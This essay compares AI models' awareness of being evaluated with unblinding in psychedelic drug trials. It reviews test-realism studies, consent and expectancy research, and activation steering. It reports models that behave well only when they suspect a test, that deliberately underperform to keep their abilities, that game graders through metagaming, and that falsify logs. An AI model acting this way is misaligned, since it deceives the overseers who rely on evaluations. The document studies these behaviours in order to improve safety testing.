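Testers have to invent scenarios for dangers that seldom arise in real conversations. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes how the institute began with Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool responses for the model under test. The auditor's inventions were often suspiciously convenient or obviously fake. The institute therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied the agent's instructions and tools.

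To check this copy, the researchers showed each model one real and one simulated session from the ordinary staff coding tasks mentioned earlier and asked which was more likely to be a test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most models did worse, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's transcripts less test-like than those from the original Petri 74% of the time.

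All the real sessions came from the institute's own use of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. People at a safety institute probably do an unusual mix of coding, so the near-chance result may not hold for a bank or a games studio. The simulated sessions came from whichever model was judging, so Opus had to compare its own work in a test with Sonnet's work in deployment. Differences in style between the two could have helped or misled Opus.

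The near-chance result comes from ordinary tasks that offered no particular opportunity for sabotage, so it does little to support the institute's finding of no confirmed sabotage. When the institute compared its sabotage scenarios with the same real sessions, the models picked out the tests much more easily, and their reasoning often mentioned how high the stakes were. A fair comparison would need real sessions with equally high stakes, and there are probably very few of those.

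### Plausible tasks and realistic details

A scenario can be hard to believe even when testers faithfully copy the software around it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that their awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

Experiments with Petri give this some support. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code. They measured the "realism win rate", how often a judge finds the test transcript more realistic than a real one. The rate would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In coding tasks where the model could cheat by altering a check that no honest solution would pass, the library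 raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator that imitates how real people write to chatbots. The generator raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, but the full conversations seemed no more realistic than before. The judge still objected to their harmful subjects and to how neatly the story developed, since people in a real crisis rarely explain themselves in such an orderly way.

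Testers should remove only one of those two clues, the tidy story. When the judge mistook a real chat for a test, it was also suspicious of harmful subjects but rarely mentioned a tidy story. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 rated real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. Suspicion of harmful requests therefore also arises in deployment and belongs in the test.

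Faulty details are enough to reveal a test of an ordinary, plausible task. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had Petri recreate the rest. Although the tasks were real, no single method of improving realism achieved a 20% win rate when Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 compared the recreations with the originals. In a high-stakes scenario, however, correcting faulty details may achieve little until the testers also make the story believable.

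### Revising a test

Testers should first measure how easily the model can tell the test from real sessions on similar subjects, and how often it mentions a test unprompted. They then need to find out which cues reveal the test, and the judge's reasoning is a useful guide. Kissane and colleagues sorted their judge's reasons into four groups: the session was too clean, the user behaved oddly, the pressure on the model seemed artificial, or the tool responses contradicted each other. After changing the cues, testers have to measure again, because a correction can create new faults. For example, the library of real material made sessions seem less clean but slightly increased contradictions between tool responses, probably because the auditor had more to keep track of.

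Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made tests more realistic by rewriting scenarios by hand and by adding a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages before the tested model sees them. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. But several models also took less initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models missed the temptations because the revised scenarios introduced them later and surrounded them with routine material.

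Making a test more realistic can make a model look safer than it is if the change hides the shortcut being tested. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20% of the runs where it notices one. If it notices the shortcut in 90 of 100 runs, testers will record about 18 violations. If it notices the shortcut in only 50 runs of a more realistic version, they will record about 10, even though the model is just as likely to take a shortcut it notices. Testers should therefore also report how often the model noticed the shortcut.

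Ahlqvist and colleagues automated the revisions. Before each move, the auditor drafts several versions of it, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the version that looks most like deployment. The table shows the realism win rates.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With automated revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
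| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four rates rose, but even the highest was still far below 50%. The revised tests also strayed from what the researchers meant to test, most of all with GPT-5.5, which took the scenario's purpose into account in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The revised tests also uncovered different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt harmful requests but more often complied when they were part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better overall, largely because the realistic versions left out the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. These results don't show that recognising a test had affected either model's behaviour, because the requests had changed too.

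A copy of the tested model both chose the revisions and scored the result. This is reasonable, since the aim is to make the test hard for that particular model to recognise, but some of the gain may come from fitting quirks in that copy's scoring. Testers should therefore keep a second detector, such as a different model or a linear probe, and some real transcripts out of the revision process and use them only for a final check. If the second detector still finds the tests easily and the testers revise again in response, they need a new detector for the next final check.

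Using the tested model as a critic also gives it some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model had tried to exploit this, but they did not study the risk.

### Why near-chance answers do not prove ignorance

An average near 50% can hide a few cases in which the model is certain. Suppose that 95% of real sessions look exactly like tests, and the other 5% contain something testers cannot fake. A model that guesses on the first kind and is always right about the second will score

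0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5%.

Suppose a model is sure it is in deployment in 5% of real sessions and in none of its tests. If it misbehaved only when it was sure, it could do so in up to 5% of real sessions and in none of the tests. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a model of this kind, which behaves by default as if someone is testing it, and proposes making deployment look more like a test. A more realistic test would not expose such a model unless the test contained convincing proof that the situation was real.

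Testers would also need a lot of data to distinguish 52.5% from 50%. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent pairs. Kissane and colleagues used two sets of real transcripts, each containing 25 to 30.

Scores far below 50% don't show ignorance either. A model that consistently picks the wrong transcript can distinguish the two but misinterprets the difference. A model may also answer dishonestly, or act on a cue that it doesn't connect with the question. The type-hint experiment by Montoya and colleagues showed that a model's failure to mention a test isn't good evidence of ignorance, either.

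Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment directly is more informative, wherever deployment contains decisions similar to those in the test. Hsu and Arnesen did this, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference regularly. Such comparisons can reveal an inaccurate test even if nobody knows what the model recognised, but they help little with disasters that have never happened in deployment.

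### How a test loses its realism

A test that seems realistic to one model may not seem so to its successor. In a further experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the win rate of ordinary Petri tests was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Each model judged tests of itself, so the transcripts differed, but the scenarios and auditor were the same.

Evaluation awareness can rise quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Figures that cheema collected from Anthropic's own audits show a rise from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to the 43% mentioned earlier for Mythos 5.2. A near-chance result therefore applies only to the models measured, and testers have to repeat the measurement for each new one.

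Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on its description. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter details of specific tests out of training text, but acknowledges that the case for doing so rests largely on intuition and still needs experiments. Developers can instead keep some scenarios secret, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check. Replay largely avoids the problem, because developers can publish the method and still draw new conversations for every release.

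## Measuring and managing expectations

A model whose training text described a test resembles a trial participant who has read about psychedelics for years, because both start with information about what will happen and what counts as a good result. Trialists can ask participants about their expectations, and can try to change those expectations through what they tell people, whom they recruit and what they promise for later.

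### Two questionnaires

The Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, which Grant Devilly and Thomas Borkovec published in 2000, has six questions and gives two scores. The credibility score covers whether the treatment seems logical and likely to work, and whether the person would recommend it to a friend. The expectancy score covers how much the person thinks and feels they will improve. Some answers are percentages, which researchers convert to the nine-point scale used for the others, so each score runs from 3 to 27.

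Credibility and expectancy scores can differ considerably. *Acceptability and Feasibility of the Transfer of Face-to-Face Group Therapy* reports on psychiatric outpatients whose group therapy moved to online chats. Before treatment, credibility averaged 18.1 and expectancy 11.2. The patients found the treatment sensible but did not expect it to help them much.

The Stanford Expectations of Treatment Scale, from 2012, has three statements about hopes and three about worries. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings for hopes and worries separately. Separate averages suit psychedelic trials because someone may expect a cure and also dread a frightening trip, and a single score would make that person look indifferent.

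Both questionnaires refer to "the treatment", which is ambiguous in a blinded trial. One participant may rate what they expect from psilocybin, while another rates what they expect from an even chance of getting psilocybin or niacin. Researchers can avoid this by asking about each arm separately.

### When to ask

Suppose a participant expects 80 points of improvement (out of 100) from the drug and 20 from the placebo. If p is the probability they give to having the drug, their overall expectancy is roughly

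p × 80 + (1 − p) × 20.

Before dosing, participants in both arms put their chance of getting the drug at 0.5, and their expectancy is 50. That evening, someone who had the drug might put the chance that they got it at 0.95, and someone who had the placebo might put it at 0.05, so their expectancies would be 77 and 23. A questionnaire given only before dosing would miss this 54-point difference.

Before dosing, Yngwe and colleagues asked participants in the Swedish trial how much they thought the treatment would reduce their depression. The average was 56.7 out of 100 in the psilocybin arm and 56.8 in the niacin arm. Randomisation makes a close match likely, so it is not evidence that expectations stayed equal after participants felt the effects. Nearly everyone later identified their arm.

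The formula also leaves out any effect of the trip itself on expectations. *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* raises the possibility that the drug resets people's expectations, and cites evidence that changes in expectations during treatment matter as well as their starting level.

Very late answers partly reflect improvement that has already happened, as in the aspirin example. In the study of online group therapy, expectancy measured after treatment correlated at 0.53 with patients' psychological quality of life at that time, compared with 0.36 for expectancy measured before treatment.

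A reasonable schedule is to ask participants what they expect from each arm on the day before dosing, after the preparation sessions, and again on the evening of the dose or the next morning. In the second round, researchers can also ask which treatment participants think they received. Later answers can show whether expectations fade, but they are weak evidence that expectations caused an improvement.

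### Psilocybin against escitalopram

The trial of psilocybin against the antidepressant escitalopram is the best-known attempt to test whether patients' expectations predict their results. It randomly assigned 59 people with depression to two 25 mg doses of psilocybin plus daily placebo capsules, or to two 1 mg doses plus daily escitalopram. According to *A critical evaluation of QIDS-SR-16 using data from a trial of psilocybin*, the day before the first dose, 55 of them rated how much they would expect to improve on each treatment. The questions were slightly unbalanced, since one referred to "two full strong doses of psilocybin" and the other just to taking escitalopram every day.

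*Assessing expectancy and suggestibility in a trial of escitalopram v. psilocybin* (Szigeti, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with the results. According to the review *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, patients expected an average improvement of 54% from psilocybin and 28% from escitalopram. It also reports that in the escitalopram arm, patients whose expectancy was 22 points higher improved by 3.9 points more on the Hamilton scale. In the psilocybin arm, expectancy did not significantly predict improvement on any of the main measures.

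*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* found the same pattern for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. It also ruled out two statistical explanations. Expectancy varied as much among patients on psilocybin as among those on escitalopram, and the average of 54 out of 100 was well below the maximum.

Some researchers think these results answer the whole complaint about unblinding. *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* argues that researchers should measure and model the influence of expectancy rather than assume that lost blinding leads to expectancy bias. That is good advice, but this trial measured expectancy before dosing, and the complaint is mainly about hopes that form afterwards. If patients' hopes ranged from 30 to 80 before the first dose and a powerful trip raised everyone's to 90, hope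 could produce a large improvement in the psilocybin arm that the earlier ratings would not predict at all. A rating between the two dosing days would have helped test this.

The sample was also small, with 30 patients on psilocybin and 29 on escitalopram. Showing that the arms differ requires comparing the two slopes directly, because a significant result in only one arm is not enough. Szigeti told PsyPost that the analysis found no evidence of large expectancy effects but could not rule out small ones.

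Suggestibility, a person's general tendency to accept suggestions, predicted improvement on psilocybin but not on escitalopram. On psilocybin, patients who scored 10 points higher for suggestibility improved by about 3.5 points more on the Hamilton scale. Suggestible people may benefit more from the setting and the therapists' encouragement, which would make the psilocybin result look more like a placebo effect, or they may respond more strongly to the drug.

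When the researchers adjusted for expectancy, psilocybin's advantage disappeared. The review attributes this to low expectations limiting patients' improvement on escitalopram, which is at least possible. Patients expected 26 points less from escitalopram than from psilocybin. If every 22-point drop in expectancy reduces improvement by 3.9 points on the Hamilton scale, that gap would reduce it by about 4.6 points. But the patients who expected least may have been those whom antidepressants had already failed to help, and they might have done badly on escitalopram whatever they expected.

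### Disappointment in control groups

The patients on escitalopram did surprisingly badly. In *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, a 2025 policy paper for the European Psychiatric Association, Destoop, Mohr and colleagues repeat the suggestion that these patients improved less than people on placebo usually do in escitalopram trials because they realised they had missed out on psilocybin. Researchers call a harmful effect of negative expectations a nocebo effect, and sometimes use "lessebo" for the smaller improvement of people who think they got the placebo.

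*Magnitude of response in treatment and control groups within psychedelic trials* (Meshkat, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 trials with 643 participants. The table gives changes in symptoms in standard deviations, where −0.5 is a medium improvement and −0.8 a large one.

| Symptoms | Control groups | Treatment groups | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.58 | −1.30 | −0.82 |
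| Post-traumatic stress | −0.75 | −1.47 | −0.89 |
| Anxiety | −0.51 | −1.16 | −0.66 |

(The columns do not subtract exactly, because the review calculated them from different sets of arms and scaled them differently.)

Control groups clearly improved, by roughly half as much as treatment groups. If disappointment reduced these gains, it did not cancel out the effects of natural recovery and many hours with therapists. Meshkat and colleagues think these improvements look smaller than those of placebo groups in mental health trials generally, though the comparison is rough because the trials differ. They list disappointment as one possible reason but could not test it because the trials measured expectancy and blinding inconsistently.

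One result from the trials for post-traumatic stress fits the disappointment theory badly. People given an inert placebo improved by 1.15 standard deviations, while those given an active placebo or low dose improved by only 0.37. An inert placebo should be the easiest to recognise and therefore the most disappointing. Perhaps a low dose of MDMA unsettles people without helping them, or the trials differed in other ways. The comparison included only seven control groups.

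Other evidence fits better. In *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, depression scores in the placebo arm hardly fell, and 7 of the 10 people asked in that arm knew what they had received. But their illness had already resisted treatment, so they may have had little chance of improving on placebo. In the Swedish trial, two people in the niacin arm took psychedelics on their own during the follow-up year, one within six weeks of dosing, while nobody in the psilocybin arm reported doing so.

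Asking the expectancy question again after dosing would measure disappointment much more directly. If expectancy scores in the control arm fell from 57 to 25 overnight, and the people whose scores fell furthest improved least, disappointment would be a serious explanation for part of the drug's advantage.

### Telling participants less

A normal consent form states which drugs and doses a trial uses and the chances of getting each. A participant who knows that the alternatives are a high dose of psilocybin and an inert capsule can identify the capsule by feeling nothing. *Modifying Informed Consent to Help Address Functional Unmasking in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* (Matvey, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) reviews trials that hid from participants the number of arms or the odds, the identity or dose of the drug, or the purpose of the control.

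In a 2018 study, researchers told 20 healthy volunteers that they might get a placebo or any of 38 drugs, although the study used only placebo, psilocybin and dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that alters perception at high doses. In a 2016 trial, Griffiths and colleagues told 51 cancer patients that they would receive psilocybin in both sessions, at doses that might range from very low to high. One dose was so low that the researchers did not expect it to have any noticeable effect.

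Participants who take a full dose of psilocybin will probably recognise it, whatever alternatives they have been told about. Limited disclosure is more promising for the control arm. A cancer patient who felt little in the first session could think that the dose was modest or that they were not very sensitive to it, and they knew that at least one session would involve a moderate or high dose. They therefore had much less reason to be disappointed than if they had recognised a placebo.

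As Matvey and colleagues point out, nobody has explicitly tested whether this works in practice. The low-dose psilocybin study described earlier, in which volunteers were told they might get any of five drugs, gives only weak support. Of its 56 volunteers, 23 said they did not know what they had received, and only 3 of the 14 on placebo wrongly thought they had taken an active drug. The researchers conclude that the masking was effective, particularly at lower doses, but the small doses alone could have produced the uncertainty. They ranged from 0.5 to 4 mg, and volunteers' ratings of the drug's effects exceeded those on placebo only from 2.5 mg upwards. Randomly assigning volunteers to a full or a limited consent form would separate the effect of the form from that of the dose.

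The main ethical objection is that people cannot properly consent to something they have been misled about. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows such changes to consent only in studies of minimal risk, which excludes every drug trial. The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, is more permissive and allows researchers to withhold information if the study needs it, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and they plan to tell participants afterwards. Ethics boards differ, but in the experience of Matvey and colleagues, many follow the stricter rule.

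Defenders reply that a participant who knows every serious risk is no less safe for not knowing the exact dose. That answers the worry about harm but not the one about choice. Seven people had to stop taking antidepressants before they could join the Swedish trial, and anyone who does that has a strong interest in knowing the odds of receiving psilocybin. Investigators in a 2018 trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress found a better compromise. They told patients that they had a 78% chance of an active dose and a 22% chance of a comparator that might contain some MDMA. They withheld the doses and the fact that the comparator was itself a low dose of MDMA. Naming drugs that nobody will receive goes further than withholding information, because it suggests something false.

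Some bioethicists also want participants to be able to withdraw their data once they learn what the researchers concealed. This is fair to participants but could bias the result, because those in the control arm who improved least may feel the most cheated.

A trial's design is also hard to keep secret, because public registries list the arms and doses and participants can look them up. The researchers in the low-dose study registered it only retrospectively, in July 2026. This kept the design out of the registry while volunteers were guessing, but it also left no record there of what the researchers had planned to measure.

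### Later access and inexperienced participants

As another remedy, Destoop and colleagues describe offering every participant the psychedelic after researchers have measured the main outcome. People in the control arm then receive the drug later rather than not at all. The offer is fair to participants and transparent, but it may also put more pressure on desperate people to enrol.

If the control group is given psilocybin after the main measurement, later measurements have no control group. Participants in the Swedish trial who were still depressed after six weeks were referred for ordinary treatment, so the two arms remained comparable for a year. By then psilocybin's advantage had shrunk from 8.3 points at six weeks to 3.7, and an advantage that small could easily be due to chance. Nobody could have made that comparison if the niacin group had taken psilocybin at week six. Trialists who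 care about lasting benefit could promise access after a year instead, but that would probably console people less.

Trials can also recruit people who have never taken a psychedelic and so cannot compare the session with an earlier trip. The Swedish trial did this, but its blinding still failed. Its participants also had hopes for the treatment, with an average expectancy of 57, close to the 54 that patients in the escitalopram trial gave psilocybin. Selecting people with low hopes would be harder, because applicants who learn that enthusiasm disqualifies them can hide it. A sample of sceptics would also poorly represent the patients who later ask for the drug.

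Even careful screening also cannot catch expectations that change after enrolment. Noorani, Bedi and Muthukumaraswamy (2023), in *Dark loops*, argue that psychedelic experiences make people want to find others and talk about what they experienced. Early participants may tell later ones what to expect, and those who are sure they had the drug have the most to tell. Goodwin's trial took two and a half years, long enough for a new book or news story to change the hopes of people who joined near the end. Contact between participants undermines the standard analysis as well as the blinding, because that analysis assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's result. Noorani and colleagues suggest that researchers either try to limit such contact or document it openly. Recording when each person joined and whom they had talked to would be a simple first step.

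### What training teaches a model about tests

The closest counterpart to expectancy in a model is what it has learned in training about what tests look like, what they measure and which answers score well. It learns some of this from text, including research papers that describe safety tests in detail. It learns the rest through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

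Heidari and colleagues followed two sizes of the open model Olmo 3 through its training. Their probe could already separate tests from real requests in the base models, which were trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made the separation clearer. It also raised the share of answers with any sign of test awareness from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger.

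Training on text about tests can change a model's results without any sign of test awareness in its chain of thought. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed (*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, 2026). The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they did not verbalise any awareness of a test. A developer who relied on the chain of thought would have no reason to doubt the better score.

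Such experiments need only ordinary-looking text. To train the model that marks tests with the symbol §, Donnelly and colleagues wrote 11 facts about an invented world, chose 75 types of document for each, such as blog posts and academic papers, and had GPT-4.1 write the documents. They then trained the model to predict this text. If made-up papers can teach a model to behave differently in tests, real papers about tests might do so too, though they are a much smaller share of a model's training data.

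If a model scores as safer after such training, it may have learned to behave well only in tests, or the documents may have made it more careful everywhere, which would be a real improvement. Researchers can tell which happened only by looking at how the model behaves outside tests.

A model's tendency to please, which resembles that of Orne's "good subject", may matter as well as its knowledge of the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on sycophantic answers, which agree with whatever the user seems to believe, also increased evaluation awareness, measured by how often a model added the type hints that earlier training had linked to tests.

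### How awareness rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that the model remarked on tests more often as its training went on. The finished model made such remarks or refused in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But the new model was no better than the older ones at identifying tests when the institute asked directly whether a scenario was one.

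So training seems to have made the model more inclined to treat a situation as a test, but not much better at telling tests from real situations. Anthropic found support for this by comparing an early and a late version of the model, using a tool that breaks activations into features that each roughly match a concept. On test scenarios, features for fake content, fiction and machine-written text were among those that had strengthened most. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, so the model's remarks could not have caused the increase.

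That set closely resembled scenarios used in training, and Anthropic suspects that its expanded safety training helped cause the rise. If so, training on similar scenarios taught the model to recognise this kind of test. The same training probably also made the model safer, since features linked to harmful AI characters weakened. Anthropic concludes, partly from steering experiments, that awareness explains some but not all of the measured improvement. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness but only modest effects on behaviour.

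Safety training cannot be the only cause of stated awareness, which also rose in OpenAI's o3 during training that included no alignment tests. OpenAI treats this awareness as part of a broader habit, metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model that decides not to run forbidden code because a monitor might notice is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It may also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

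Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment. On the ability tests, mentions of alignment testing stayed at zero, so a search for them would have missed the increase. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning plausibly strengthens the habit because guessing what the grader rewards often helps a model earn the reward.

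Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In an impossible coding task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of the ability training and release. In a scenario where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log-falsification scenario described earlier, however, both figures fell close to zero. Metagaming also occurs in real use, but OpenAI confirmed it in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

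### Which remedies carry over to models

Withholding test designs from training data is the counterpart of limited disclosure, without the problem of consent. Deckenbach and colleagues' result gives the idea some experimental support, which it previously lacked. Developers can also keep a whole family of test scenarios out of safety training, so the model has not practised on anything similar. But filtering text cannot stop a model from learning about graders by being graded, as o3 did. It would also remove material that a model needs to help with safety research.

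Researchers can compare checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, but they cannot return a patient to the state they were in before reading about psilocybin. Training changes many things at once, as it did in Sonnet 4.5, so it is hard to isolate the cause of a difference between early and late checkpoints. A better design trains two copies of the same checkpoint and varies only the suspected cause. For example, one copy could train on documents about safety tests and the other on the same amount of text about something else.

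| Copy trained on | Unsafe acts in tests | Unsafe acts on replayed real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about tests | 3% | 7% |
| Other documents | 6% | 7% |

The documents halved the rate in tests but did not change it for real requests, so the better score is misleading. If the first copy had scored 3% and 4%, most of the improvement would have been real. Developers would have the resources to do this for a few kinds of training material but not for every one.

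Testing an early checkpoint because it knows less about tests would repeat the mistake of recruiting only sceptics to a trial. The checkpoint might behave more naturally, but it is not the model the developer plans to release.

Promised access has no direct counterpart in AI testing, since a model does not lose a treatment by being in the control condition. But its attention to what the subject stands to gain or lose is worth borrowing. Apollo Research tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model deliberately underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead developers to remove its abilities. Testers who want to measure ability should therefore avoid giving the model such clues.

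Whether testers should tell a model that it is being tested depends on what they want to learn. If they want to predict its behaviour in deployment, they should not mention the test, because real users will not announce one. Falsely assuring the model that the situation is real is a poor substitute for saying nothing. If such assurances appear mostly in tests, later models may learn to treat them as a sign of a test, and developers may need models to believe them when they are true.

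Telling a model that it is being evaluated is useful when testers do so in every run and vary something else. OpenAI did this with o3 in the scenario about unwelcome consequences. In some runs a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and in others a score below it would. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the runs where a high score would block release. Since every run contained the same announcement, the difference must come from the stakes.

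## Preventing the subject from noticing: anaesthesia, amnesia and activation steering

A consent form cannot stop a person from noticing a strong drug, so a few researchers have given such drugs to people who were unconscious or who would later forget the experience. The closest equivalent for a language model is activation steering, which can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested without changing the test.

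### Ketamine under anaesthesia

Trials over two decades have found that ketamine relieves depression quickly, but *Placebo's role in the rapid antidepressant effect* (2023) notes that the drug's effects on thought and perception probably reveal who received it. As described earlier, midazolam does not hide these effects well.

Lii, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Trial of Ketamine Masked by Surgical Anesthesia in Depressed Patients*, avoided the problem by recruiting 40 adults with major depression who were about to have routine surgery. Under their usual anaesthetic, the patients received a randomly assigned infusion of either ketamine (0.5 mg per kg of body weight) or saline. The patients, investigators and care staff did not know which infusion each patient received.

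Over the next three days, depression scores on the MADRS were 5.8 points lower in the ketamine group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% CI from 13.3 points lower to 1.6 higher). On the first day, scores had at least halved for 60% of the ketamine group and 50% of the placebo group. After the last follow-up visit, 36.8% of patients guessed their treatment correctly, and guesses were split in similar proportions in the two groups. None of the trials of a full psychedelic dose described so far blinded patients nearly this well.

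Lii and colleagues conclude that ketamine had no greater effect than placebo, but that conclusion is too strong for their result. The study was too small to distinguish a 5.8-point advantage from none, and such an advantage would be larger than psilocybin's in either of Compass's phase 3 trials. Judging by its margin of error, the study would have needed roughly 135 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

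Lii and colleagues later added an analysis of depression scores by which treatment patients guessed they had received. Any link between believing one had ketamine and feeling better is hard to interpret, because the patients had felt nothing of the infusion and guessed only after the last visit, when their own recovery was one of the few clues they had. Guessing from recovery is the benign unblinding described earlier, and asking patients soon after they woke would have avoided it.

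Half the placebo group responded within a day. Boris Heifets, the senior researcher, connects this with hope, and Bai, in *Does Drug Effect or Power of Belief Explain Ketamine's Antidepressant Effect?*, quotes him as saying that instilling hope sets off "a physiological mechanism". He may be right, but the trial had no untreated group, and everyone in it also had an operation, an anaesthetic and a good deal of attention. Many were probably relieved that the surgery was over, so nobody knows how much of the 50% placebo response hope caused.

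The anaesthetic's own effects are the hardest to rule out. Lii and colleagues cite research in which anaesthetics relieved depression at doses high enough to suppress the brain's electrical activity, and they did not standardise which anaesthetic patients received. If the anaesthetic relieved depression in both arms, it could have hidden a benefit of ketamine. It could also have removed that benefit, either by preventing a conscious experience that ketamine needs in order to work or by blocking the brain processes through which ketamine works. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Anaesthesia Prove Ketamine Placebo?* asks the question many readers took from the trial. Because of these possible effects, the trial cannot prove that ketamine is a placebo.

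Heifets also suggests that the psychedelic experience may not be crucial to ketamine's benefits. This would follow if ketamine had clearly helped unconscious patients, but the trial did not establish that it helped them. Neither hope nor a remarkable experience could have explained a clear advantage over placebo, so that result would have been far more informative than the one the researchers got.

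### Psilocybin without the memory

The University of Wisconsin's *pilot recap study in healthy volunteers* aimed to find a dose of midazolam that allows a psychedelic experience but causes amnesia for it, according to the study's registration. *Electrophysiological effects of psilocybin co-administered with midazolam* reports that the volunteers took 25 mg of psilocybin and received enough intravenous midazolam for mild to moderate sedation.

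The researchers had to show that volunteers had the trip and then lost the memory of it. During the session, volunteers rated how far their perceptions differed from normal. The next day, they tried to tell the questions they had been asked from new ones, according to the trial's MedPath listing. High ratings followed by poor recognition would mean that both had happened.

According to the review *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory*, the pilot suggested that blocking the memory may weaken psilocybin's lasting benefits. The pilot was small and open-label, so this is only weak evidence. The method also starts blinding late, because the volunteers were awake, and both they and anyone sitting with them could recognise the drug while it was acting.

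A larger trial from the same programme will give people either 25 mg or 1 mg of psilocybin, combined with either midazolam or salt water (MedPath lists the arms). Its participants have had a mild decline in wellbeing but have no mood or anxiety disorder. Suppose wellbeing improved by these invented amounts:

| | Salt water | Midazolam |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mg psilocybin | 10 | 5 |
| 1 mg psilocybin | 4 | 3 |

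The full dose has an advantage of 6 points without midazolam and 2 points with it. A sceptic could attribute the 4-point difference to hope that faded when people forgot their trip. A therapist could say that people need to remember an experience to learn from it. The explanation could also be purely chemical, because midazolam blunts neural plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections, and psilocybin may work by increasing it. Researchers can use the design to measure midazolam's effect on people given the low dose, but the design alone can't separate these explanations. According to Veeva, the researchers will also use brain scans and magnetic stimulation. These may help test the chemical explanation.

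Inducing anaesthesia or amnesia adds a second treatment, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the drug's measured benefit shrinks, the second treatment may have removed bias or blocked the drug's real effect.

### How steering works

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can derive a direction for being tested from pairs of prompts such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:", much as Heidari and colleagues did for their probe. With h for the activations at the end of a prompt, the direction is

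v = average of (h_test − h_deployment).

While the model works through a safety test, they replace each activation h at the chosen layers with

h − λv,

where λ sets the strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the test prompts average (3, 1) and the deployment prompts (1, 0), then v is (2, 1). With λ at 0.6, an activation of (4, 5) becomes (2.8, 4.4).

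Testers then run the same prompts with and without steering and compare the behaviour. They can repeat this as often as they like, with no surgery and no lasting effect on the model. But steering is also a second treatment, so, like anaesthesia, it may itself affect the result.

### A model whose test behaviour was known

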